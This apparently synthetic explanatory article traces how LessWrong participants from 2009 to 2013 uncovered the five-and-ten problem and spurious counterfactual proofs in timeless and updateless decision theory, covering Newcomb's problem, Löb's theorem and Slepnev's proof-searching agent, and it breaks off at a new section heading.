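# How LessWrong commenters found the five-and-ten problem and spurious proofs in decision theory, 2009–2013, and what later forums did

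## Background: agents that reason about their own decisions

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. Most versions treat the agent as separate from the situation it is reasoning about. The agent works out what would follow from each option and picks the one with the best result. This picture does not fit well when the agent is a computer program that can read its own source code. The program's choice is the output of a fixed calculation that is itself part of the world, and the program may be able to prove things about that calculation before it has finished choosing.

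Between 2009 and 2013, a small group on the web forum LessWrong tried to specify exactly how such a program should decide. They were thinking of artificial intelligence, particularly systems that might inspect or rewrite their own code, but they worked mostly on toy problems. Readers of their posts found a flaw in natural-looking designs. The program could prove a true statement about an action it was not going to take, and choose badly because of that proof.

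### Newcomb's problem

Much of the work started from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and credited to the physicist William Newcomb. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. In LessWrong discussions, the predictor is usually a being named Omega, as in Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem*.

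| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument for taking both boxes is that it pays $1,000 more whatever the predictor forecast. But an agent who takes only one box will very probably find it full. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box get $990,000 on average, while those who take both get $11,000. One-boxing has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

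Evidential decision theory uses the second calculation. It weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, so it recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. Because the act can't change what is already in the boxes, the theory recommends taking both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* reports the usual defence of taking both, which is that one-boxers end up richer only because the problem rewards irrationality.

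Evidential decision theory has its own awkward case, the smoking lesion. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent that enjoys smoking abstains because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining does not lower its risk of cancer. The LessWrong group wanted a theory under which an agent would take one box in Newcomb's problem and also smoke in this case.

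Causal decision theory relies on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would happen if the agent took a particular action, such as taking both boxes, even if it will not take that action. Philosophers mostly assumed that the agent already had these counterfactuals, but someone writing a program has to specify where they come from.

### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded LessWrong, had alluded for some time to a solution called timeless decision theory (TDT) but had not published it. On 13 August 2009 Wei Dai, another member, gave up waiting and posted an alternative, *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai also asked why Yudkowsky had never mentioned that TDT was mainly about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the result of a calculation one knows how to do but has not done. Yudkowsky replied within a week with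 a summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009).

In its shortest form, TDT is the instruction to "choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". Yudkowsky explained the idea with two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to multiply 123 by 456. Anyone who sees 56,088 on the Mars display knows what the Venus display shows, though neither machine affects the other. Yudkowsky therefore added a node to the causal diagram for the abstract calculation, with arrows from it to both physical calculators. An agent's decision gets the same kind of node. To evaluate an action, the agent sets that node's value, disconnects it from its usual causes, and works out the effects on everything downstream. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is downstream because Omega made it by working out the same computation, so an agent that one-boxes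 gets a full box. Yudkowsky admitted that the theory was incomplete because it had no general method for drawing the diagram when computations depend on other computations, or reason about them without simulating them exactly.

Dai's proposal, which later acquired the name updateless decision theory (UDT), does without the diagram. The agent is a program S. It receives an input X, containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It cares about how certain other programs P1, P2, P3 and so on will run, and the physical universe may be one of them, with S somewhere inside it as a subroutine. For each possible Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways those programs might run, written as a list of execution histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. It then returns the Y that maximises

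Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) · U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩),

where U is the agent's utility function and the sum runs over all such lists.

The theory is "updateless" because the agent never uses X to throw out the programs that X seems to rule out. In Dai's first example, Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for the $100 the agent has. On tails, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it has nothing to gain by paying. Dai's agent instead evaluates paying and refusing as policies chosen before the toss. If Omega predicts perfectly, paying averages $5,050 (half of $0 plus half of $10,100) and refusing averages $100, so the agent pays. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), forum member AlephNeil summarized the theory as choosing the strategy with the greatest expected utility,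 calculated before conditioning on any observation. The same rule favors one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because Omega can see the agent's strategy and gives a one-boxer $1,000,000 and a two-boxer $1,000.

This assumes that the agent can work out P_Y, which means knowing how the programs would run if S returned Y. Dai had no method for doing so. He assumed a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies beliefs about the consequences of each output, and he listed the handling of mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. The problems that readers later found all concern this missing method. In August 2010, Vladimir Slepnev proposed one method, a proof-searching agent, which replaces intuition with proof. It looks for proofs of "if I do A, utility is U" and takes the action with the best proven result.

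### "What if I did otherwise?"

Suppose a deterministic program must output either 5 or 10, and its code makes it output 10. Then "the program outputs 5" is false in the way that "123 × 456 = 56,089" is false, because no possible run of the code makes it true. When the program evaluates what would happen if it output 5, it is working out the consequences of a mathematical falsehood.

Conditional probability doesn't help an agent that already knows its own choice. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of both together divided by the probability of the action. For an action the agent is certain not to take, that is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the difficulties facing agents that are part of their own environment, makes this point and considers the reply that no real machine is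 ever certain what it will do, since a cosmic ray might always flip a bit. But an agent that nearly always turns left may reason that it would turn right only if its circuits were damaged, and that a damaged agent would do badly. Its estimate of what happens if it turns right is now well-defined, but is a poor reason for turning left because it assumes broken hardware.

Formal logic counts too many statements about false conditions as true. In ordinary logic, "if P then Q", called material implication, means only that it is not the case that P is true and Q is false. So whenever P is false, the implication is true for every Q. Because 123 × 456 is 56,088, it is true that if 123 × 456 = 56,089, the program receives a million dollars, and also true that if 123 × 456 = 56,089, it receives nothing. Likewise, a system that can prove "not P" can prove "if P then Q" for every Q. This is closely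 related to the principle of explosion, by which every statement follows from a contradiction.

So for an action A that the agent does not take, "if I do A, I get U" is true for every value of U. A statement like this that is true only because the agent does not do A is a spurious counterfactual, and a valid proof of one is a spurious proof. The logic is correct, but the agent can choose badly if it treats the statement as information about what A is worth.

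The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem, which goes back to an example that Gary Drescher gave on LessWrong in 2009. An agent that wants money can take either $5 or $10. The LessWrong wiki page *5-and-10* gives a short version in which the agent supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always takes the larger sum, concludes that the $5 must be the larger sum, and takes it. A second version on the same page uses material implication. The agent reasons that it will never take the $5 because $10 is better, so "I take the $5" is false. It then reasons that because a false statement implies anything, taking the $5 implies an arbitrarily high utility, which makes the $5 look like the best choice.

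This is plainly absurd as an informal argument, and whether an actual program would reason this way depends on what it can prove about itself. The second version needs the step "I will never take the $5", which the agent reaches by trusting its own decision procedure to choose well. If the procedure acts on proofs, the agent is trusting that what it proves is true. Mathematicians had known since the 1950s that a formal system can prove very little of that kind about itself.

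### Provability and Löb's theorem

The proof system in most of the LessWrong examples is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It consists of axioms about zero, counting, addition, multiplication and induction, plus rules of inference. Programs can be coded as numbers, so PA can prove facts about a program's output, even when that program is the one searching for the proof.

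Proofs can be coded as numbers too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, every formula A has a code number, and Prov(A) is the arithmetical statement that some number p codes a correct proof of A from the axioms of PA. Statements about what PA proves can therefore be written in the language of PA.

Such a system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. A sound system must be consistent, since a contradiction is never true, but a consistent system can be unsound. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the enlarged system is also consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but its new axiom is false because PA contains no proof of a contradiction.

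PA is sound, and one might expect it to be able to say so, at least one statement at a time: "if B is provable, then B". In 1955 Martin Löb showed that it almost never can. Löb's theorem states that if PA proves "if B is provable, then B", then PA proves B. In symbols:

if PA ⊢ Prov(B) → B, then PA ⊢ B.

The statement "if PA proves that 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5" is true, because PA does not prove that 2 + 2 = 5. But PA cannot prove this statement, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Since PA can refute 2 + 2 = 5, the statement is equivalent to "PA does not prove that 2 + 2 = 5", which means that PA is consistent. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for PA, that if PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

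To prove Löb's theorem, suppose PA proves Prov(B) → B. Gödel's methods give a self-referential sentence L that is provably equivalent to "if L is provable, then B."

1. PA can reason that if L is provable, then so is "if L is provable, then B", because the two are equivalent.
2. PA can also reason that if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable. Combining this with step 1, if L is provable, then B is provable.
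3. By the supposition, B follows from the provability of B. So PA proves "if L is provable, then B".
4. That statement is equivalent to L, so PA proves L. It follows that PA proves "L is provable", and with step 3 it proves B.

Löb was answering a question from the logician Leon Henkin. Gödel had built a sentence that asserts its own unprovability, which is true but unprovable. Henkin asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable. Löb's theorem implies that it is, and therefore that it is true, even though nothing outside the sentence seems to support it.

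An agent that acts on proofs can get into a similar loop. If finding a proof of some statement makes the agent act in a way that makes the statement true, then "if this is provable, it is true" may be easy to prove, and Löb's theorem then implies that the statement itself is provable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, later published Patrick LaVictoire's primer on the theorem. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the primer, quotes LaVictoire as saying that the theorem is of interest because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

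### LessWrong and the decision theory list

LessWrong was then a very young site, started in February 2009 according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory*, or in early March according to the EA Forum. Members wrote posts, readers replied in branching threads, and anyone with an account could vote posts and comments up or down. Objections often came quickly and included numbers. Under Yudkowsky's summary of TDT, one commenter described a tournament of Prisoner's Dilemmas in which the player submits a program to face programs running TDT. Submitting a causal decision theorist earned 6 points and submitting a TDT agent earned 5, so a TDT agent choosing what to submit would choose the causal decision theorist. Someone replied that the case was interesting but fell outside the class of problems TDT was designed for. Other comments were blunt, and several readers told AlephNeil that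 the explanation of UDT had not helped them at all.

Many of the same people also wrote to one another on a private mailing list, decision-theory-workshop. It was in use by April 2010, when Drescher proposed a problem there in which an agent with a great deal of computing power does worse than a more limited one. LessWrong readers saw the problem a year later, in Slepnev's *Example decision theory problem* (2011). Slepnev asked there whether the forum could produce the insights such problems needed, or whether the group should "keep working as a small clique". One commenter wanted the work done on LessWrong, both to draw in new people and because the clique could go weeks or a month between emails. When another member later advertised a new group in *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*, a reader pointed out that the decision theory list already existed but was dormant.

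The list matters for assigning credit because its members may have criticized an idea privately before it first appeared in public in a LessWrong post, and the public threads do not always show who raised an objection first.

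## 2009 to early 2010: Gary Drescher's comment and the first version of the problem

Yudkowsky posted his summary of TDT on 19 August 2009. Within two days, Gary Drescher, whose book *Good and Real* (2006) deals partly with Newcomb's problem, posted a critical comment. Drescher liked the theory but suspected that it assumed its conclusion. TDT stipulates that when an agent considers a different output for its decision, every other run of the same computation changes too. Someone who takes both boxes accepts that the predictor's simulation matches their actual choice, but denies that it would have matched a different one. Drescher wanted a theory that derived this link instead of stipulating it, especially for agents that resemble each other only roughly.

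The same comment contained a much simpler example, in which nobody predicts anything.

### Drescher's example

An agent can take any of the actions A1 to An, and action Ai is worth i. The agent knows some facts about the world and itself, draws inferences from them, and takes the action that implies the best result. Suppose there are seven actions. The agent first looks at A7 and correctly values it at 7. It then considers A6:

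1. Suppose I choose A6.
2. I maximize utility, so whatever I choose is worth at least as much as any alternative.
3. A7 is worth 7.
4. Therefore A6 is worth at least 7.

But A6 is worth 6. Each step is valid, and the contradiction comes from the false supposition in step 1. A mathematician would correctly conclude that the agent doesn't choose A6. The agent, however, wanted to know what A6 is worth, and it can't learn that from a contradiction, because anything follows from one.

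Drescher's solution was to bar the agent from using some of what it knows. An agent that sets aside the fact that A6 is worth 6 can infer without contradiction that A6 is worth at least 7, and may well take it. It may equally take A1, since the same four steps make every action look at least as good as A7. An agent that instead sets aside the fact that it maximizes utility gets the right value for A6. Logic alone doesn't determine which fact to set aside. This is the five-and-ten problem with different numbers, although LessWrong members later disagreed about which argument that name covers.

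For Drescher, decision theories differed in which facts an agent sets aside. An agent follows causal decision theory if it keeps physical law and every fact about the past and present except those about its internal decision-making. Leaving the rule for what to set aside vague results in evidential decision theory. An agent that also reasons from facts about the future becomes a fatalist and finds all choice futile.

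### Yudkowsky's surgery

Yudkowsky's answer grew too long for a comment, so he made it a post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2009). His answer relied on the step in which TDT sets the value of the decision's node and cuts the node off from its causes. This "surgery" is the method for computing counterfactuals associated with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It matters for Drescher's example because it stops anything from passing back up to the node's former parents.

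The agent sets the output to A6 and learns nothing about why it might have chosen A6, so step 4 never happens and A6 keeps its value of 6. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who discovered that the agent had chosen A6 should infer that the agent rated it highest, but TDT's formula doesn't use that inference. In the discussion below the post, he illustrated the difference with the Kennedy assassination. If a reliable source tells you that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, you conclude that someone else did, but on the standard account, no one else would have shot Kennedy if Oswald hadn't.

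A reader asked whether the arrow in Yudkowsky's formula was material implication, and another answered that it was a counterfactual. The distinction matters to the formula because every spurious counterfactual would count as true if the arrow were material implication.

Drescher agreed that TDT avoids the A6 mistake, given a suitable graph. But the surgery works only because someone has already placed the values of the actions upstream of the choice and the payoff downstream. If someone drew "the value of A6" as an effect of the decision, setting the output to A6 could raise that value, and the surgery would not prevent the bad inference. Yudkowsky had no procedure for finding the graph. He called working out the causal structure of reality "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a human-level AI, and left people to draw the graph themselves.

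He did have an argument about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the agent has inspected its own source code and Omega's, and still doesn't know what it will choose. Its choice and Omega's earlier act remain correlated, though neither causes the other. The rules of causal graphs then require a common ancestor that the agent hasn't observed, and the only candidate left is the output of its own calculation. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that TDT assumes its answer, but it takes the correlation as given in the story, while an agent in the world would have to discover it.

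Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, needs the same kind of graph. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT* (2026), jessicata quotes them admitting that finding this graph is perhaps the theory's largest open problem. She argues that counterfactuals about the outputs of computations do not exist.

### Dai's reply: substitute the answer and run the program

Dai thought UDT handled the example without a graph. In the thread under Yudkowsky's post, he described a small world-program that gives S the statement "the value of action Ai is simply i" and looks up the value of whatever action S returns. To evaluate A6, S replaces its own call with "return A6", works out how the program would end, and gets 6. S never considers that it is a utility maximizer because, Dai wrote, it is "simply not programmed to think that". He then qualified this, saying it assumed that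 the mathematical intuition subroutine worked by substitution.

That is a large assumption. Substitution is easy when the world-program visibly calls S. But *Towards a New Decision Theory* also covers programs that call some other subroutine, S′, which is written differently from S but always gives the same output. A predictor in Newcomb's problem could easily be built this way. S′ contains no call to S that the agent could replace, so it must reason about what S′ would return if S returned A6. If it does this by ordinary logic, it is reasoning from a false statement again, and it can follow Drescher's four steps.

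Yudkowsky described his own approach as splitting Dai's subroutine in two. One part invents a causal graph, which he called "still magic". The other updates the graph for a given output, which Pearl had explained how to do. Yudkowsky also doubted that an agent could run the universe with a different answer substituted, because the computer's transistors exert a gravitational pull on everything around them, and the agent can't calculate all of their states before it has finished calculating.

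Dai returned to the thread after reading one of Pearl's papers and now defended the suspect assumption. He argued that when UDT predicts the consequences of A6, it *should* assume that A6 has the higher expected utility, because a similar agent facing the same decision would then choose A6 too. Once the prediction is finished, the assumption "pops off the stack and goes away". A separate routine then computes the utility of the predicted consequences, so the false belief does no harm.

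But the prediction itself may already be wrong. Suppose the subroutine is given that S always maximizes the final payoff and that A7 leads to a payoff of 7. From "S returns A6" it can infer that the program ends with a payoff of at least 7. It then drops the assumption but passes on the prediction, and the utility routine reads a payoff of at least 7 from the predicted history. A subroutine that draws every valid inference will make this prediction, but one that only runs the program with "return A6" inserted will not. Dai's defense works for the second kind, but he had not specified which kind he meant.

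### Simulated beliefs and worlds that may not exist

Another reader thought the agent was confusing a simulated belief with its own. When the agent imagines choosing A6, the imagined agent believes that A6 is best, but the real one needn't agree. Simulating a piece of paper with "1+1=3" written on it doesn't make you believe that 1+1=3. So the simulated agent can draw all the usual conclusions, and the real agent can apply its own utility function to the results and take A7.

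A reply called this a possible approach but asked for formal rules about which inferences the agent may carry out. The agent has to learn something from the simulation, such as that the box would be full in Newcomb's problem. A rule would therefore have to let the agent use the contents of the box but not the conclusion "A6 is the best action", and nobody in the thread wrote one.

Another commenter objected to the supposition itself, arguing that an agent considering A6 may work out what a world with A6 in it would be like but may not assume that such a world exists. The agent then can't infer that "A6 is best", because that inference requires a real maximizer that actually chose A6. The commenter suggested that this was the same as cutting the action node from its causes in a causal graph. The proposal therefore has the same gap, because it rules out one bad inference without explaining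 how to work out what else that world contains.

The position also fits UDT, which Yudkowsky credited jointly to Dai and another LessWrong member, Vladimir Nesov. As Yudkowsky understood their theory, the agent gives weight even to universes that it would normally know to be inconsistent, such as one where the third decimal digit of pi is 3 instead of 1. He assumed that such universes would come with causal graphs, but Dai replied that the graphs didn't sound like his theory.

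### Metacircular decision theory

Drescher had his own proposal for deciding which facts to omit, which he called metacircular decision theory. The agent makes this decision as a second, higher-level choice. It picks the omission that leads to the best outcome when it then evaluates its ordinary actions, and repeats the process until the choice stops changing. In Newcomb's problem, an agent does better if it keeps the fact that its code matches the simulation's and omits what either of them chooses, so it takes one box.

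The proposal had a flaw that showed up in Drescher's own example. An agent that omits "A6 is worth 6" may choose A6, believe it has done very well, and see no reason to change what it omits. Drescher noticed this and edited the comment to add a check that the winning choice is consistent with all the known facts.

Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that the agent needs some theory to judge which omission leads to the best outcome, and its starting theory may approve of itself. Suppose a causal decision theorist adopts the procedure at 7 a.m. It will see the benefit of acting like a TDT agent wherever its source code has physical effects after 7 a.m. But if Omega examined it at 6 a.m., nothing it does now can cause Omega to fill the box, so it will still take both boxes in that case. That answer is stable but wrong by the group's standards. Drescher soon described his proposal as "hastily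 specified and too simpleminded to be correct".

### Did *Good and Real* already contain the problem?

Some of the surrounding puzzles certainly come from the book. Drescher referred readers to it for a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor simulates what the agent would do on seeing $1 million in the large box, and puts the money there only if the simulated agent takes that box alone. In Section 6.3, Drescher described a variant with two simulations and argued that it can be rational to give up the $1,000 even when the large box is visibly empty. He thought this resembled Nesov's puzzle about paying Omega after a coin toss, but said Nesov's version was cleaner.

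The A6 example, however, seems to have been new in 2009, although the book may contain a similar but less formal one. In the August comment, Drescher cited the book for a point about how people value uncertain outcomes, but he didn't cite it when he set out the seven actions. He also told LessWrong readers that anyone who had looked at the book could tell that "formalism is not my forte".

### February 2010: a choice that seems to change pi

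Timeless decision theory (TDT) tells an agent to treat its choice as setting the output of its own computation and of every other computation that depends on it. Drescher asked Yudkowsky what "depends on" meant. Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on C if supposing different outputs for C lets us infer, in at least some cases, new logical facts about D's output. Drescher found a counterexample and, at Yudkowsky's suggestion, posted it on 4 February 2010 as *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*.

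The example adapts the transparent boxes. The agent makes a decision, C. The predictor runs an infallible simulation, D, of whether the agent would take only the large box on seeing $1 million there. It also picks an enormous number i and runs a computation, E, to check whether the ith digit of pi is zero. The agent knows i but can't calculate the digit, so it gives zero a probability of 10%. The predictor fills the large box if either the agent would one-box or the digit is zero, but not both.

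Now the agent sees the million. If it takes one box, D is true, so the digit isn't zero. If it takes both, D is false, so the digit is zero. Different outputs for C imply different facts about the digit, so the digit depends on the agent's choice by Yudkowsky's definition. An agent that badly wants the digit to be zero will therefore take both boxes, which is absurd because its choice can't change the digit.

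The cost shows up when we average over the possible digits, assuming the agent takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty.

| Policy on seeing $1 million | Digit isn't zero (90%) | Digit is zero (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $900,100 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $101,000 |

If a zero digit were worth another billion dollars to the agent, both averages would rise by $100 million and the gap between them would stay the same.

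This mistake closely resembles the August one, in which the agent reasoned back from a supposed choice to the value of an action. Here it reasons back to a digit of pi. Surgery blocks the first inference, but the definition of dependence allows the second, through the box that the agent can see.

Yudkowsky replied that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two repairs, one of which was to build a complete graph of which mathematical facts make which others true. Drescher asked what the arrows in such a graph would mean and why they would never form a loop. He also argued that if an agent could work out mathematical counterfactuals in general, it could ask directly what its own one-boxing would lead to and wouldn't need the rest of TDT.

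Yudkowsky preferred the other repair, treating facts learned by physical observation differently from facts learned by mathematical reasoning. The agent knows that exactly one of D and E is true only because it looked in a box. Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold up. Someone who reads the output of an automatic theorem prover has learned a mathematical fact by looking at a machine. And if the predictor told the agent, as a mathematical result about the program that runs the universe, that the million is in the box, the agent could make the same mistake without looking in the box.

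In the thread under Drescher's post, Yudkowsky tentatively suggested a more specific rule. Once a computation has finished and affected something physical, the agent should draw it as a physical cause, and let the contents of the box descend from D and E separately. Changing C then changes the box but not pi. He admitted that the rule looked "a bit ad-hoc", but thought it helped with another case. In that case, Omega tells you that you and Agent X will make the same move in a Prisoner's Dilemma, but X is just a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. Your cooperating wouldn't change what is on the paper. Readers argued about this case too, and some thought you should cooperate because Omega has guaranteed matching moves. The next reply pointed out that the rule was circular, because the arrows can't define dependence if the agent needs to know what depends on what before it can draw them.

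UDT had its own version of the difficulty. One commenter modeled the pi example as a world-program in which the predictor calls S, the same subroutine that makes the agent's choice, and this gives the right answer. Drescher wrote another program in which the predictor examines a fixed copy called S1. If S and S1 are the same, both programs describe the situation accurately. But in the second, changing S's output doesn't change the prediction, so the agent takes both boxes. Drescher agreed that the first program was the right one but asked what principle selected it, since whoever writes the world-program may already be deciding what depends on the agent's choice.

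### Dai's fix: choose a whole strategy

Later that month Dai reported a bug in his own theory. His post of 19 February 2010, *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*, described two identical agents that want the same thing. One receives the input 1 and the other receives 2. Each must answer A or B without communicating with the other. They get $10 each if their answers differ and nothing if they match.

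The original UDT, now called UDT1, considers one input at a time. The agent that receives 1 compares answering A with answering B. If it expects its twin to give the same answer, both are worth nothing. If it thinks the twin is equally likely to say either, both are worth $5 on average. Either way the answers tie, and the twin faces the same tie. Since they run the same program, they are likely to break the tie the same way and get nothing.

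Dai's revision, UDT1.1, chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs before looking at the input.

| Answer to input 1 | Answer to input 2 | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $20 |
| B | A | $20 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings are still tied for best, but the tie is harmless because both agents carry out the same calculation and settle on the same mapping. If that is the second row, the agent with input 1 answers A and the agent with input 2 answers B.

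McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, set out the two versions side by side. UDT1 uses Dai's original formula to score each output for the input it has received. UDT1.1 instead finds the mapping f with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

and then returns f(X) for whatever input X arrives. Here M is the mathematical intuition, which now gives the probability of the execution histories E if the algorithm implemented the whole mapping f. The price is a much longer list of options. With two possible outputs there are 4 mappings for two inputs, 1,024 for ten, and more than a million for twenty.

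Whether an agent chooses actions or strategies still matters for newer theories. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes 1,000 identical agents with different serial numbers. If at least one of them pays $1 to volunteer, every agent that didn't volunteer gets $1 million. Agents that choose a whole policy can arrange for exactly one agent to volunteer, provided they all break the tie between the thousand possible volunteers in the same way. According to the post, agents that choose only their own action would probably all refuse.

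UDT1.1 changes what the agent chooses between but doesn't define M any further. One commenter argued that Dai hadn't needed the change, because UDT1 would play the game perfectly if it had an intuition on which answering A to input 1 leads to the $20 outcome and answering B leads to nothing, and the reverse for input 2. Another objected that this was cheating, because it meant choosing the strategies first and then calling them mathematical intuition. The first commenter replied that it was only an existence proof, and that how to come up with such an intuition was an open problem.

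## August 2010: a proof-searching agent and the objections its readers raised

Vladimir Slepnev, who posted on LessWrong as cousin_it, published his proof-searching agent in August 2010 in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*. He had first sent the idea to the decision theory list, then copied it into a LessWrong comment. He made it a post when the readers Blueberry and jimrandomh asked for one. He claimed credit only for the formalization, which he said built on Nesov's idea of "ambient control", Dai's UDT and Yudkowsky's TDT.

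Nesov explained ambient control on 5 September 2010 in *Controlling Constant Programs*. On this view, an agent controls anything whose behavior it can infer from its own decision, including a distant prediction of that decision. LessWrong's wiki page *Ambient decision theory* describes the theory as a variant of UDT that uses first-order logic in place of Dai's mathematical intuition subroutine.

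### The algorithm

Slepnev's model consists of two programs. The first, agent(), takes no input and returns a number representing an action. The second, world(), calls agent() and returns the resulting utility. Both are deterministic, and the agent has the source code of both, so it has nothing to observe. The task is to write an agent() that makes world() return the highest utility possible, for many different worlds the programmer hasn't seen.

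Newcomb's problem becomes a very short program. Action 1 is taking only the opaque box and action 2 is taking both.

```
def world():
    opaque = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    extra = 1000 if agent() == 2 else 0
    return opaque + extra
```

The first call to agent() is the predictor's forecast and the second is the actual choice. The agent then works as follows:

1. It goes through every proof up to a fixed maximum length.
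2. It records each theorem of the form "if agent() = A, then world() = U".
3. When the search ends, it finds the recorded theorem with the largest U and returns the A in that theorem.

Here the agent needs to prove only two easy theorems. If agent() = 1, the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and the extra is 0, so world() = 1,000,000. If agent() = 2, the opaque box holds 0 and the extra is 1,000, so world() = 1,000. Neither proof uses the code of agent(). The agent returns 1 and gets 1,000,000.

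One reader worried that two of these agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma would call each other forever. They wouldn't, because each agent lists proofs about the code without running it, and stops at the length limit. Slepnev suggested that an agent that has found no suitable theorem by then could return a random action or zero.

Another reader asked why the agent needed proofs, since it could replace the calls to agent() with 1, then with 2, and check which number made world() return more. This also works for the program above. The substitution fails in a version that Nesov gave in *Controlling Constant Programs*, where the predictor runs agent2(), a program that always gives the same output as agent() but whose code may look nothing like it. This is the case of Dai's S′. An agent that replaces only the calls to agent() will treat the forecast as fixed, calculate that taking both boxes always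 adds $1,000, and take both. Since agent2() also returns 2, the agent gets $1,000. A proof-searching agent that can prove the two programs equivalent proves the same two theorems as before and takes one box.

Slepnev called this requirement "a very strong condition". He also restricted his claim to worlds that depend only on what agent() returns. A world that could inspect the agent's code or count its steps could penalize any particular design, so no agent would do well in all such worlds.

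### Why only one utility per action is provable

An agent that returns 1 has also reasoned from "agent() = 2", which is false. A false statement implies everything, so it isn't obvious what stops the agent from proving that taking both boxes is worth a billion dollars.

Slepnev answered that an agent that proved this would take both boxes. The agent makes the "if" part of any theorem true by acting on it, so "agent() = 2" would be true and world() would have to return a billion. But it would actually return 1,000, so PA would have proved something false.

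A reader then spelled out the argument in more detail and showed that the agent can prove only one utility for each action. Assume PA is consistent. Let x be the action the agent returns and y the other action, and let Ux and Uy be the largest utilities the agent proves for them.

1. The agent acts on the largest utility it finds, so Ux is at least as large as Uy.
2. The agent really does return x, and PA can prove this by following the program's run. If PA also proved two different utilities for x, it would prove that world() returns two different numbers. So x has only one provable utility.
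3. Suppose the agent proves two different utilities for y. Then it can prove that "agent() = y" implies a contradiction, and therefore that it implies any utility at all, including one larger than Ux.
4. That would make Uy larger than Ux, which step 1 rules out. So y has only one provable utility too.
5. The agent has already proved 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2. Those are therefore the only provable values, and it returns 1.

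Step 3 works only if the proof of the contradiction is somewhat shorter than the length limit, because the agent has to extend it into a proof of a theorem about a large utility without exceeding that limit. The argument doesn't rule out a contradiction whose proof is right at the limit.

Another reader understood the argument but couldn't see why the agent didn't use it too. The agent can find both easy theorems. If it could also follow the five steps, it would conclude that it returns 1 and therefore doesn't return 2. From that it could prove that returning 2 yields a billion, and it would take both boxes.

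The reader worked out the answer and added it to the comment. The argument assumes that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. People reasoning about the program can assume this, but this agent acts only on what PA proves.

A commenter under Nesov's post put the point more generally: if the agent proves that it will take some action, and has enough room left to extend the proof, it will go on to prove that another action has an enormous utility and take that one instead. So if PA is consistent, the agent never finds the first proof early enough to extend it this way. A reply in the same thread mentioned the chicken rule as a way to guarantee that the agent never proves an action impossible. Under this rule, the agent takes any action that it proves it won't take.

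Nesov concluded that the agent doesn't need anyone to supply it with counterfactual worlds. When a one-boxing agent proves that taking both boxes yields 1,000, it is describing a world that can't exist, but it can't prove that the world is impossible, so the description looks consistent to it. Slepnev hoped that results like this would eventually make separate theories of counterfactuals unnecessary. His result covered only an agent's reasoning about itself, and he expected the approach to "fail miserably" if one agent reasoned about another.

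### Could physics supply the counterfactuals?

A reader called torekp found counterfactuals much less mysterious, because they follow from physical laws. If you doubled the temperature of an ideal gas at constant volume, its pressure would double, and this is true even if nobody heats the gas.

Benja, another commenter, turned this into a procedure for making decisions. For each option X, you take the state of the world at the moment of choice, replace yourself with a version that has decided on X, and run physics forward. You then choose the option with the best future. Benja used to think that decisions could be modeled this way, but gave a case where it goes wrong. Omega makes two identical physical copies of you and has them play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Because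 the procedure replaces only one copy, defecting always looks better, so both copies defect.

Benja thought we should instead ask what would happen if the program returned a different result, which would change both copies. It wasn't obvious that this question meant anything, and Benja saw Slepnev's post as an answer to it. torekp accepted these "logical" counterfactuals as a supplement but still wanted the physical kind, because people usually don't have their own source code or proofs about what their actions will lead to.

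### True statements that mislead

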